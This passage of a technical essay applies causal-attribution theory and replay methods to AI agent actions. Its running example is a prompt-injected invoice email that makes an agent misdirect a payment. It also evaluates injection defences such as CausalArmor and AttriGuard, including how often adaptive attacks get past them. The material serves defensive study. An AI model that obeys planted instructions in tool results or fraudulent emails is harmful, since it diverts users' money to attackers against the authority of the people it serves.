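None of these tests distinguishes a decisive cause from one of many. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, defines a cause's *degree of responsibility* as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, the result already depends on each winning vote, so each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change before the result depended on any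 one vote, so each scores 1/6.

| Case | But-for cause | NESS cause | Modified Halpern–Pearl cause | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original invoice case | The message | The message | The message | 1 |
| Duplicate documents | Neither | Each document | The pair; each document is part of it | 1/2 each |
| Joint errors | Each error | Each error | Each error | 1 each |
| Backup injection | Neither | The message read first | The message read first | 1 or 1/2 for the message read first; 0 for the other |

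Chockler and Halpern's measure uses the original 2001 definition, which counts each duplicate document as a cause. Each document can therefore score 1/2, even though it is only part of a cause under the modified definition. The backup injection's score depends on which imagined situations the investigator allows. If the investigator can remove the first email and still suppose that the agent ignores the other, no further change is needed and the score is 1. But the case assumes that the other email would have worked, so an investigator may consider it unreasonable to suppose that the agent ignores it. That investigator has to remove both emails, which lowers the score to 1/2.

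The two joint errors score 1 each, which adds up to 2, so these scores are not shares of a loss. The scores also depend on what the variables represent. If an attacker plants ten false records, any one of which would have worked, each record scores 1/10. The attacker's decision to plant them scores 1, because without it there would have been no false records. Assessing a person's responsibility therefore requires a variable for what that person did.

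Some evidence suggests that people judge in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments in which Chockler and Halpern's measure was better than a simple counterfactual model at predicting how people assigned responsibility within groups. This supports the measure as a description of human judgement, but it doesn't show that those judgements are correct.

*Blame* is a separate quantity that depends on what someone knew before acting. Chockler and Halpern calculate it as an average:

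degree of blame = Σ (degree of responsibility in a situation) × (probability of that situation)

A person's degree of blame is the sum of their degrees of responsibility in every situation they considered possible, each weighted by how likely they thought it was. In an example from "Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach", ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but nobody knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

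Suppose a deployer believes that one in fifty notices of new bank details is fraudulent, and lets its agent act on every notice unchecked. If every fraudulent notice would succeed, the deployer's degree of blame for a stolen payment is 0.02. A lawyer might reply that recent warnings should have raised the deployer's estimate to one in two, which would raise the degree of blame to 0.5. Chockler and Halpern recognise this kind of dispute when they discuss a doctor who did not know about a drug's side effects but should have. When software takes the action, someone also has to decide whose beliefs to use.

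Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out of their degree of blame, so it is not a moral measure. An attacker who intends to steal but expects the injection to work one time in five has a degree of blame of only 0.2 for the theft.

### When the same input does not always lead to the same action

The equations above give one result for each set of inputs, but a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so an agent can read the same text twice and act differently. A message may therefore raise the chance of an action without guaranteeing it.

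One solution is to include the random draw in the context, *u*, with the other background facts. The question is then whether the agent would have acted differently with the same draw but without the message. This question has a definite answer in the causal model, but repeated tests may not reveal it.

Suppose a shopping agent picks a $90 product in 60% of runs when a listing falsely says that the $60 one is out of stock, and in 10% of runs otherwise. Out of 100 equally likely random draws, 60 would lead to the $90 product with the false claim and 10 would without it. If those 10 are among the 60, the claim made the difference in 50 of the 60 purchases. If they are among the other 40 draws, it made the difference in all 60. Both possibilities fit the test results, so the chance that the claim was a but-for cause of a given purchase is between 83% and 100%. If the agent had picked the $90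 product in 50% of runs without the claim, the range would be 17% to 83%, which is too wide to show whether the claim was probably a but-for cause.

The invoice case avoids this problem. If the attacker's account number appears only in the message, an agent that never saw the message almost certainly would not produce that number. The message is therefore a but-for cause of the payment going to that account, even if the agent would have ignored the message nine times out of ten. False text is harder to identify as a cause when it makes an agent more likely to do something it sometimes does anyway.

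Another approach drops the assumption that the same causes always have the same effects. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) generalises counterfactual dependence to models without this assumption, and uses it to define actual cause. This suits language models better, because it doesn't require a hidden fact about what the same draw would have produced.

An input can raise the probability of an action without causing it, and sometimes an actual cause makes the action less likely. Suppose the supplier emails a warning that gives the fraudulent account number and tells customers not to use it. Such warnings probably prevent misdirected payments overall, but once, the agent copies the number from the warning and sends a payment to that account. The warning is a but-for cause of that payment, but the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that courts do not treat an act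 as the cause of a harm if it made the harm less likely.

### Program steps as causes

An agent's run is a sequence of steps by several programs, and a handful of variables may describe that sequence poorly. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) defines causes directly on a log of programs exchanging messages. It starts with a violation, such as a stranger gaining access to someone's account, and looks for the causes in two phases.

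1. They find the shortest opening part of the log that is enough for the violation, so that every possible run containing those steps would also end in it. They call this a *Lamport cause*. It leaves out whatever happened too late to matter.
2. They remove steps that only kept the programs running. To test a step, they replace it with a dummy that returns an arbitrary value. If the violation still occurs for every such value, the content of the step was irrelevant and the step was only a *progress enabler*. A smallest set of steps that still guarantees the violation is an actual cause.

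In the paper's main example, a user asks three notaries whether a server's key is genuine and accepts the majority answer. All three falsely vouch for an attacker's key, and the user sends the attacker a password. The user needed three replies to continue, but only two had to be false for the attack to succeed. The analysis therefore gives three independent causes, each containing a different pair of notaries.

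For the duplicate documents, the method would give two independent causes, one per document, because either document was enough to cause the payment. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition gives a single cause containing both documents, because both would have to change to prevent the payment. The second result is useful to someone cleaning up the document store, who needs to know that both documents must be removed, and the first to someone deciding whether a particular document could have caused the payment alone.

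Datta and colleagues' method fits a trajectory well. It uses a simple programming language without branching and allows the order of steps to vary between runs, but it requires every run containing the chosen steps to end in the violation. A language model agent that obeys an injection only some of the time does not meet that requirement unless the analysis also fixes the agent's random choices.

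### Choosing "the" cause

Under every test here, the theft of the $40,000 has many causes, including the attacker's message, the genuine invoice, the company's request to pay it and the deployer's decision to connect the agent to a signing key. People still talk about "the" cause. John Stuart Mill argued in the nineteenth century that there is no scientific basis for picking one condition out of the full set, and that people choose according to their purpose. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, makes the related complaint that "the cause" in tort law can mean either something that contributed or the contribution that someone considers most significant. He wants courts to settle the factual question of whether something contributed separately from how far responsibility should extend.

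Norms strongly influence which input people call the cause. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argues that equations alone cannot explain people's causal judgements and adds a theory of what is normal. In a later version by Halpern and Hitchcock, an imagined alternative counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. A mailbox without a fraudulent message is more normal than a mailbox with one, so the message counts as a cause. A company that never reads its email is less normal than one that does, so nobody blames the theft on reading email.

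Whether people count a missing safeguard as a cause can depend on what they expected. The earlier version of Bankr's agent had a rule about Grok's replies, so the rule's absence stands out as a cause of the May 2026 transfer. If Bankr had never had such a rule, and nobody in the industry used one, its absence might have seemed like a background condition, although the equations would be identical.

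Breaking a norm is different from causing harm. Datta and colleagues illustrate this with the film *Flight*, in which a pilot drinks and takes cocaine before flying, but the plane goes into a dive because maintenance staff did not replace a faulty part. Similarly, a deployer may have broken its own policy by running an outdated model, but that breach is not a but-for cause of the loss if the current model would have sent the same payment to the same account.

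## Finding the cause by replaying and altering a recorded run

To apply any test of causation, an investigator has to work out what would have happened if something had been different. Nobody can rerun a car crash with the driver going slower, but an agent is software, so an investigator can often restore a recorded run to an earlier point, change one thing and let the agent continue.

### Tracing one output to the passages behind it

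The simplest such experiment involves one answer from one model. *Context traceback* means finding the passages in a model's input that contributed most to a given output. In the invoice case, the email-reading agent's input is the mailbox and its output is the answer with the new account number, so a good method should return the attacker's message.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to score a passage. Leave-one-out deletes the passage and measures how much less likely the model becomes to give the same output. This is the but-for test expressed as a probability, so it also fails on duplicate documents. Another method shows the model each passage alone. This handles duplicates but misses passages that work only in combination. If one text says that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone would lead the model to answer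 that Alice is taller than Charlie.

The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, copes with both. It averages the difference that a passage makes when added to every possible combination of the others:

φ(*Tᵢ*) = Σ [ |*R*|! (*n* − |*R*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*R* ∪ {*Tᵢ*}) − *v*(*R*) ]

Here *n* is the number of passages, the sum runs over every set *R* that leaves out *Tᵢ*, and *v*(*R*) is the probability that the model gives the output when it reads only *R*. The weights make every order of adding the passages count equally. Two duplicate records each score 1/2, because whichever is added first produces the whole effect. Two passages that work only together also score 1/2 each, since the effect appears only when the second is added. You therefore can't tell from equal scores whether deleting one record would have prevented the payment.

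A long input has too many combinations of passages to test them all, so TracLLM narrows the search. It splits the passages into groups, scores each group, keeps the highest-scoring ones and splits those again, repeating until it has a fixed number of single passages (five by default). In one test with instructions planted in long documents, 94% of the passages TracLLM returned were malicious, compared with 17% for leave-one-out and 68% for a Shapley estimate that took slightly longer. TracLLM took about 400 seconds per output. Showing the model one passage at a time took 4 seconds and did equally well because each planted instruction was enough on its own. When two planted texts worked only together, testing one passage at a time found 14% of them and TracLLM found 95%.

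TracLLM returns five passages regardless of how many are malicious. When the attacker planted a single instruction, it found 93% of the malicious passages, but only 24% of the passages it returned were malicious. An investigator should therefore treat the returned passages as candidates and test each by removing it. Asking a model which passages it relied on takes less computation, but an attacker can manipulate the answer. GPT-4o identified 60% of the malicious passages in one test, but only 36% after the researchers added instructions not to cite them.

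Several later methods trace poisoned documents in retrieval systems. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) reports that AttnTrace reduces computation by using signals from the model's attention (the internal weights that link each word to earlier text), and that RAGForensics and RAGOrigin look for the responsible documents. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) narrows the search from a document chunk to a span of characters. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) criticises RAGForensics because the method can't start until someone doubts an answer. That limitation matters for prevention, but someone investigating a misdirected payment already has a suspicious output.

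Traceback covers a single model call. If the investigator applied it to the purchasing agent, it would return the email-reading agent's answer, which is correct but doesn't show where that answer came from.

### Replaying a whole run

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) extends the experiment to a whole trajectory and treats that trajectory as a structural causal model. At each step, the agent has a state, chooses an action and receives an observation, which is whatever the tool returned.

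1. Choose a rule that scores the outcome. In the invoice case, the score could be 1 if the money goes to an account other than the supplier's, and 0 otherwise.
2. Restore the exact state before a chosen step, including the standing instructions, the list of tools and every message so far.
3. Change one thing at that step.
4. Let the agent make all its later decisions again until the run ends.
5. Repeat many times, because the model's choices vary, and compare the share of bad outcomes with the original result.

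Shah defines five changes that an investigator can make:

| Intervention | What changes | Example from the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | The model chooses again from the same state | The email-reading agent answers again from the same mailbox |
| Action | The investigator dictates the action | The answer gives the supplier's real account number |
| Observation | The investigator replaces what a tool returned | The mailbox search returns only the genuine invoice |
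| Context | The investigator edits the earlier history | The purchasing agent's instructions now forbid unregistered accounts |
| Policy | Another model takes over from that step | A newer model drafts the transfer |

Shah's attribution method relies on resampling because it redraws a decision without adding anything new. Shah reports each effect with a confidence interval, which can be wide. For example, if none of 20 continuations pays the attacker, the true rate of payment could still be as high as 16%.

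### Checking that the replay matches the original

Shah's demonstrations use mocked tools, which are stand-ins that return reproducible results, and don't cover real tools with side effects. An investigator can't send $40,000 a hundred times, so replaying the invoice case requires a substitute bank. The replay's results then depend on how closely the substitute behaves like the real bank.

The model may also answer the same prompt differently each time. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites a test in which running one prompt 1,000 times, at the setting meant to remove randomness, produced 80 different answers. They varied because the server's calculations changed slightly with its load. Shah accepts this variation and measures how often a replayed step gives the recorded action.

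Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that Shah publishes no figure for that match. They took snapshots of a test environment in 24 states and restored each one several times. The restored copies agreed with each other in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in a stream of random numbers, and saving it removed every difference. An investigator should therefore compare an unaltered replay with the original run, not only with other replays. The experiment used no language model, and the differences never changed the final result, so it shows that a replay can differ from the original run but not how often this leads to a wrong attribution.

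Restarting a run can also change its result, even when no action is altered. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for this with a placebo. They restore the run five times, each time replacing the same action and letting the agent finish. They then restore it five more times with the agent's original action and subtract the second success rate from the first.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also warn that editing only what the agent sees can mislead an investigator. Suppose the purchasing agent had saved the false account number in the supplier register before it paid. If the investigator deletes the email from the agent's history but leaves the register as it was, the agent can still find the false number there. To learn the email's total effect, the investigator has to restart the run from a point before the agent read it.

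### Locating the decisive step

When an investigator resamples an early step, every later step runs again too. A harmless early step can therefore seem important because the later, decisive step came out differently the second time. Shah deals with this through a *point-of-commitment* rule, which takes the cause to be the latest step where resampling still changes the outcome. A step counts as changing the outcome if the confidence interval for its effect excludes zero.

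The rule names only one step, so it is poorly suited to failures that require two. Shah therefore also calculates Shapley values for steps, where *v* is now the chance of a bad outcome when the investigator holds some steps at their recorded actions and redraws the rest. Shah tested this on a constructed three-step model in which the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. Those two steps scored 0.44 and 0.45, and the irrelevant step scored about 0.

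Those scores follow from *q*, the chance that a redrawn step goes wrong. The recorded run was bad, and redrawing both steps gives a bad outcome with probability *q*², so the total to be explained is 1 − *q*². Shah gives this as 0.91, which makes *q* 0.3. Holding one bad step fixed while redrawing the other raises the chance of failure from 0.09 to 0.3, and holding both raises it to 1. Each step's share is the average of those two increases, (0.21 + 0.70)/2 = 0.455. Redrawing the steps one at a time would instead give effects of 0.91 for the earlier step, since the later one runs again too, and 0.70 for the later step. These add up to 1.61, far more than the total to be explained.

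Shapley values would suit the joint-errors case because, unlike degrees of responsibility, they divide the total effect between the two errors. But they are shares of a change in probability, and a court may have good reasons to divide the loss differently.

### A four-step chain with a known answer

Shah tested the method only on small models with a planted cause. Mahale built another such model to show how the choice of measure changes the answer. It has four steps, and each gives 0 or 1:

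- *a*₀ is a fair coin toss that affects nothing.
- *a*₁ is a retrieval, also a fair coin toss.
- *a*₂ is a fair coin toss that affects nothing.
- *a*₃ is the tool call that executes the decision. It copies *a*₁ with probability 0.9 and does the opposite otherwise.

The outcome is *y* = 0.5*a*₁ + 0.5*a*₃. In the recorded run *a*₁ and *a*₃ were both 1, so *y* was 1. Mahale then calculates four quantities for each step:

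- The *total effect with fresh draws* is the average change in *y* when the investigator redraws the step and every later step makes a new random choice. This is Shah's measure.
- The *total effect with reused draws* lets later steps respond to the change but gives them the same random numbers as in the recorded run.
- The *direct effect* is the change when the investigator forces every later step to repeat its recorded action.
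- The *mediated effect* is the total effect with reused draws minus the direct effect. It passes through what later steps did in response.

| Step | Role | Total effect, fresh draws | Total effect, reused draws | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₀ | Inert | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *a*₁ | Decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| *a*₂ | Inert | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
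| *a*₃ | Executing tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

With fresh draws, the inert *a*₀ has the same effect as the decisive retrieval, *a*₁. Redrawing *a*₀ makes *a*₁ run again, so *a*₁, *a*₃ and *y* each average 1/2. Redrawing *a*₁ gives the same result. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal on every run of this chain, so more repetitions would not distinguish them.

Reusing the draws solves that problem, because redrawing *a*₀ then leaves *a*₁ unchanged and the effect is exactly zero. But a decisive step can also score exactly zero. In about one run in ten, the tool call *a*₃ does the opposite of the retrieval *a*₁, and it will do so again with the same random number. If the redrawn retrieval changes from 1 to 0, the tool call changes from 0 to 1, and *y* stays at 0.5 because the direct path and the path through the tool call cancel out. The retrieval's direct effect on those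 runs still has a size of 0.25. In Mahale's chain, the paths cancel exactly only when they have equal weight.

A step can also score zero because redrawing it always gives the same action. If *a*₃ copied *a*₁ every time, all of its effects would be zero even though the outcome depends on it. Mahale recommends reading each effect next to the rate at which redrawing changed the action. If that rate is zero, the investigator hasn't measured the step's effect and should dictate a different action instead.

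An investigator also cannot always report what percentage of an effect passed through later steps, because the direct and mediated effects can oppose each other. For example, a retrieved document may directly support approving a loan but also lead a later check to raise a flag. In a variant of the chain with opposing paths, the total effect is 0.30, the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated effect is 0.40, so the mediated "share" is 133%.

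Mahale ran Shah's point-of-commitment rule on 60 recorded runs of the original chain, and it picked the executing tool call every time. In 52 of those runs, however, the retrieval had the largest total effect with reused draws. Mahale does not count this disagreement as an error in Shah's rule, because the tool call is where the outcome became inevitable, while the retrieval is the step whose own action made the difference. Anyone who reports "the cause" of an agent's action has to say which of these they looked for.

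Reusing random draws is harder with a real language model than in this chain. Once the altered run contains different words, the model's next-word probabilities change, and the same random number may select another word. When the probabilities differed by 18%, the best way of matching the two runs kept their word choices the same 82% of the time. With the simplest way, they matched between 0.4% and 63% of the time, depending on the size of the vocabulary and how the probabilities were spread. Another problem is that direct effects can rest on a combination that the agent would rarely produce. In the chain, the tool call would stay at 1 one time in ten after the retrieval changed to 0. Mahale has published a plan for testing a live system but has not run it, so the evidence for these measures comes from constructed examples.

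### Asking a model to read the transcript

Asking a language model which step in a finished transcript went wrong takes much less work than replaying and altering the run. *Who&When*, a benchmark from 2025, tests this on failed runs of multi-agent systems, where the right answer is the earliest mistake that decided the failure. The benchmark's algorithm-generated runs average 9 steps and its hand-crafted ones 29. Shah puts the best early accuracy at about 14%.

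That figure is even weaker than it sounds, because a random guess beat every prompting method on the short runs in the original GPT-4o results. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) reprints those results.

Accuracy has since improved considerably. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave the task to newer models without special methods. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on an open model's internal activity as the model read each step. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects the 20% of steps that look least like a normal run, then passes them and the steps around them to an existing method called CORRECT.

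| Method | Exact step, short runs | Exact step, long runs | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% | Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, whole transcript at once | 13.5% | 3.5% | Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 15.3% | 8.8% | Liu and colleagues |
| Classifier on internal activity | 45.4% | 33.3% | Jin and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | Zheng and colleagues |
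| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | Zheng and colleagues |
| CORRECT with selected steps | 58.7% | 31.0% | Zhang and colleagues |

The best result over the whole benchmark is Zhang and colleagues' 50.0%. On long runs, which are closer to a real investigation, the best method names the right step 39.3% of the time. Zheng and colleagues' percentages for long runs all fit a test set of 28, so that score is 11 correct answers, and its lead over the others may be luck.

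Newer benchmarks show much higher scores, but some of their tests are easier than they look. *Who&When Pro* creates failures by inserting an error into a successful run, so the error's location is known. Jin and colleagues' classifier reaches 91.4% there after training on the same benchmark. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that inserted errors leave traces. In the two agent systems that record the agent's reasoning, a simple word-based classifier picked the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs, even though it read each step separately and couldn't compare it with anything earlier. In one of those systems, the reasoning also stopped right after the inserted error. Models trained on labels for these inserted errors scored nearly 100%, then lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps.

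Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and could confirm a decisive step in only 66. In most of the others, the agent had given up while the goal was still reachable. In the benchmark data they examined, the labelled step was usually the last one, so always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Induced actions suit attribution better than these failures because they involve something the agent did, such as misdirecting a payment.

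Counting finished transcripts can mislead in a similar way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of 9,199 successful attacks in one collection reached the agent through a service's response. But 84.6% of the labelled tasks used that route to deliver their attacks, so the count doesn't show which route works best.

Canale and Soulis test a model's diagnosis without labels, by checking whether it can repair the run. A model reads the transcript of a failed run and proposes one replacement action, and the original agent continues from there. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. There were 5 failures that no model repaired. A successful repair is better evidence than agreement with a label, but Canale and Soulis note that it can succeed without being at the failure's earliest cause.

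*Who&When*'s definition also has a gap for induced actions. As Jin and colleagues formalise it, only the agents' own actions can be the cause. In the invoice case, a method that scored 100% would therefore identify the email-reading agent's answer as the cause, rather than the attacker's message.

### Attributing one part of an action

Failure attribution applies only to runs that failed, but Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, aim to explain any action, including one that seemed to go well. They reveal the trajectory to the model one component at a time and record how likely the final action becomes. Each component's score is the gain in log-probability it produces, ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁, where ψᵢ is the log-probability of the action after component *i*. Within the highest-scoring components, they score each sentence by adding the drop in log-probability when the sentence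 is deleted to a second number that compares the sentence on its own with the full context.

They tried this on nine trajectories from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, eight of which they designed themselves. In one, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommends a $1,000 chair after the user reports that an expensive laptop paid off. Nine cases illustrate the method but can't establish how often it is right. The method also favours whichever text comes first. If two planted records give the same account number, the first will produce most of the gain and the second will seem to matter little.

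Liu and colleagues also ask where each part of an action came from, since different parts can have different sources. When an airline's agent cancels a booking, the decision to cancel may rest on a policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the customer's first message. Their benchmark, A³Bench, has 1,396 questions of four kinds: which policy an action rested on, where one of its details came from, how a failure spread and what led to unsafe behaviour.

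The method uses three small open models that were not part of the run. Each model measures how sensitive the choice between the real action and an alternative without the detail in question is to each earlier piece of text, giving more weight to text related to the question. If the three models disagree, another language model chooses among their top candidates. The method found the right source for 64.5% of 1,041 held-out questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models tested. On *Who&When*, it reached only 23.8% on short runs and 15.5% on long ones.

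In the invoice case, asking why the agent paid should lead to the company's request, while asking where the account number came from should lead to the email-reading agent's answer and then to the attacker's message. Both answers are right, because the message determined only where the payment went. But this method never reruns the agent. Liu and colleagues warn that its results describe evidence in the visible history and do not establish causal mechanisms or assign responsibility.

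### The email-reading agent's answer or the signed transfer?

Suppose an investigator has the full trajectory of the invoice case and a substitute bank. When the email-reading agent answers again from the same mailbox, it passes on the attacker's account number 40% of the time. The purchasing agent pays whatever account it receives in 90% of runs and otherwise stops to check. Redrawing one step at a time would then give these results:

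| Redrawn step | Attacker paid, fresh draws | Attacker paid, reused draws |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent asks for the bank details | 36% | 100% |
| Email-reading agent answers | 36% | 40% |
| Purchasing agent orders the transfer | 90% | 90% |

The attacker got the money in the recorded run, so 100% means the change had no effect. Fresh draws misleadingly make asking for the bank details appear to matter as much as answering with the wrong ones, as in Mahale's chain. Reusing the recorded draws corrects this and shows that the email-reading agent's answer has the largest effect. Under the point-of-commitment rule, the cause is the order to transfer the money, because choosing again at that step still saves the money one time in ten.

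That result also depends on how many times the investigator runs the test. With only five continuations from the transfer order, there is a 59% chance that the attacker gets paid in all five. The investigator would then see no effect at that step and, under the rule, would pick the email-reading agent's answer instead. Redrawing the signature never shows an effect, because ordinary code signs whatever order it receives.

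Dictating a change is more reliable but less selective. The attacker gets nothing whether the investigator deletes the message from the mailbox, corrects the email-reading agent's answer or corrects the account number in the transfer order. *SIRCA* (2026), a study of root causes in agent runs, identifies this as a general weakness of looking only at the final outcome, because steps that pass an error on are hard to tell from the step where it began. The investigator can tell them apart by checking what information each agent had. The purchasing agent received a false number and used it correctly. The email-reading agent had both the genuine invoice and the attacker's message, and chose the wrong account.

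The email-reading agent's answer, which the attacker's message led it to give, is therefore the better choice for identifying which agent's decision sent the money to the wrong account. The transfer order is better for identifying where the company could last have stopped the payment, and the deployer may reasonably put its new safeguard there because a check on the final account number would also catch errors from every other upstream system.

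## Why influence on an action differs from authority over it

*Influence* is the effect an input had on an action, whether or not that effect was permitted, while *authority* is the right to decide the action. An investigator who replays a run may learn that a tool's answer determined where a payment went, but the replay doesn't show whether anyone had given the tool the authority to decide that.

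An example from Ahad, Hossain and colleagues' *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) shows the difference. A user tells an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give the account number. In one run, the agent looks up the number with a banking tool and pays Alice. In another, a tool's result contains a planted instruction to pay Mallory instead, and the agent follows it. Both payments depend on outside content, and the agent could not have paid Alice without the lookup. But the user chose Alice and the tool only supplied her account number, whereas nobody with authority chose Mallory.

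Alice's account number is a *delegated value*, a detail that the principal leaves for another source to supply. Agents would be much less useful without delegated values, because a user who had to type in every detail might as well make the payment themselves.

### CausalArmor: comparing the request with outside text

Some defences against prompt injection measure influence while an agent is running and step in when outside text has too much of it. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, describe one that starts work when an agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending money. It uses leave-one-out to score how much each piece of context supports the action:

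Δ_X(*Y*) = log P(*Y* | *C*) − log P(*Y* | *C* without *X*)

Here *Y* is the proposed action and *C* is everything the agent has read. *X* is either the user's request, *U*, or one piece of outside text, *S*. Dividing by the length of *Y* in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, gives a normalized score, Δ̄. CausalArmor flags a piece of outside text if

Δ̄_S > Δ̄_U − τ

where τ is a margin that the deployer sets. At τ = 0, the default, CausalArmor flags any outside text that supports the action more than the user's request does. Another model then removes instructions from the flagged text and tries to keep the facts. CausalArmor also blanks out the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the text, and the agent chooses again. Commercial models often don't reveal the probabilities in the formula, so a smaller open model estimates them.

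According to the *Causal Armor* slides (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), this test assumes that the user's influence is at least as great as the context's in a normal run, and that a successful attack makes the context's influence greater.

That premise can fail when the user leaves a value for a tool to look up. Suppose the agent is almost certain to propose the transfer to Alice once it has read both the request and the lookup result, and the call is 20 tokens long. Without the lookup result, the agent would have to guess an eight-digit account number, with a one in 100 million chance of being right. The lookup result's score is ln(100,000,000)/20, or 0.92. Suppose also that the agent would propose the same transfer one time in 1,000 if it had the lookup result but not the request. The request's score is ln(1,000)/20, or 0.35. CausalArmor would flag the lookup result, even though the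 user asked for this payment.

### AttriGuard and AgentSentry: rerunning with weakened text

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, try to avoid this problem by separating information from control. A web page may supply an account number, but it shouldn't be the reason that the agent makes a payment. Before each tool call, AttriGuard runs a test:

1. It keeps the agent's earlier actions as recorded and rewrites the outside text to weaken its pull. Structured data becomes plain prose, and "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. A stricter setting also weakens claims that one step requires another.
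2. The agent chooses its next action again after reading the rewritten text.
3. AttriGuard compares the original call with the new ones. It allows the call if the rerun made an identical one and blocks it if the rerun didn't use that tool at all. If the rerun used the same tool with different details, another model sees the user's task and decides.

The agent uses the original text for its real work, because rewriting can lose details. When He and colleagues had an agent work only from weakened text, it completed 61.8% of ordinary tasks instead of 70.6%.

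*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that runs its test whenever a tool returns text. It looks for passages meant to direct the agent, removes them and checks whether the agent would still propose the same action. If these checks suggest that the text has taken control of the agent, the agent continues from the cleaned text so that the user's task can still go ahead.

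All three teams tested their systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The table gives their results for a standard attack in which planted text is disguised as an important message from the user. Each pair shows the figure without the defence, then with it.

| Defence | Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
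| CausalArmor | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5% → 0.6% | 53.6% → 56.3% |
| CausalArmor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.3% → 0% | 89.4% → 82.5% |
| CausalArmor | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1% → 0.1% | 92.8% → 86.6% |
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.0% → 0% | 57.6% → 67.4% |
| AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B | 22.1% → 0% | 59.8% → 54.4% |
| AgentSentry | GPT-4o | 33.2% → 0% | 78.4% → 76.3% |
| AgentSentry | Qwen3-Max | 33.4% → 0% | 85.6% → 80.4% |

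Attackers succeed more often when they adapt to the defense. In a test by He and colleagues, an automated attacker that knew how AttriGuard worked made up to 200 attempts on each of 61 tasks. It succeeded on 6.6% of the tasks with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama. On another benchmark, DoomArena, CausalArmor cut an adaptive attacker's success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the two older defences, which did less well. Averaged over three kinds of attack, between 12.0% and 13.0% of attacks got past CausalArmor, depending on the agent's model, and between 1.5% and 7.3% got past AttriGuard. CausalArmor intervened unnecessarily in 45% to 66% of harmless tasks and AttriGuard in 21% to 26%, compared with 2% to 5% for AgentSentry. These figures come from a competitor's tests on different models, but one would expect a high rate of false alarms if delegated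 values resemble attacks.

### An audit that changed only the source of one value

In an ordinary test of a defence, the attacked run contains text that the harmless run doesn't, the agent proposes a different action, and the user hasn't authorized that action. If the score changes, it isn't clear which difference caused it. Ahad and colleagues therefore wrote 24 matched cases, six for each of four actions: sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to Slack, a workplace messaging service.

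In one version of each case, the user's request contains a value the agent needs, such as Alice's account number. In another, a legitimate tool returns the same value. The user's permission, the action and its intended effect are the same in both. A third version replaces the action with one the user did not authorize, such as paying Mallory.

The researchers scored each version with CausalArmor's measure, which is the support from the user's request minus the support from outside text. They calculated it with Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A version with a lower score looks more like an attack.

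| Result | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Average change when a tool supplied the value instead of the user | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Cases in which that change made the action look more like an attack | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average further change when the action became unauthorized | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Cases in which the harmless change moved the score further | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

The score works as a measure of influence. Almost all of the harmless shift, 99.7% with Llama and 96.4% with Gemma, came from the value that had moved. The score also contains some information about authority, since unauthorized actions scored worse on average. But a large shift could just mean the agent had looked something up.

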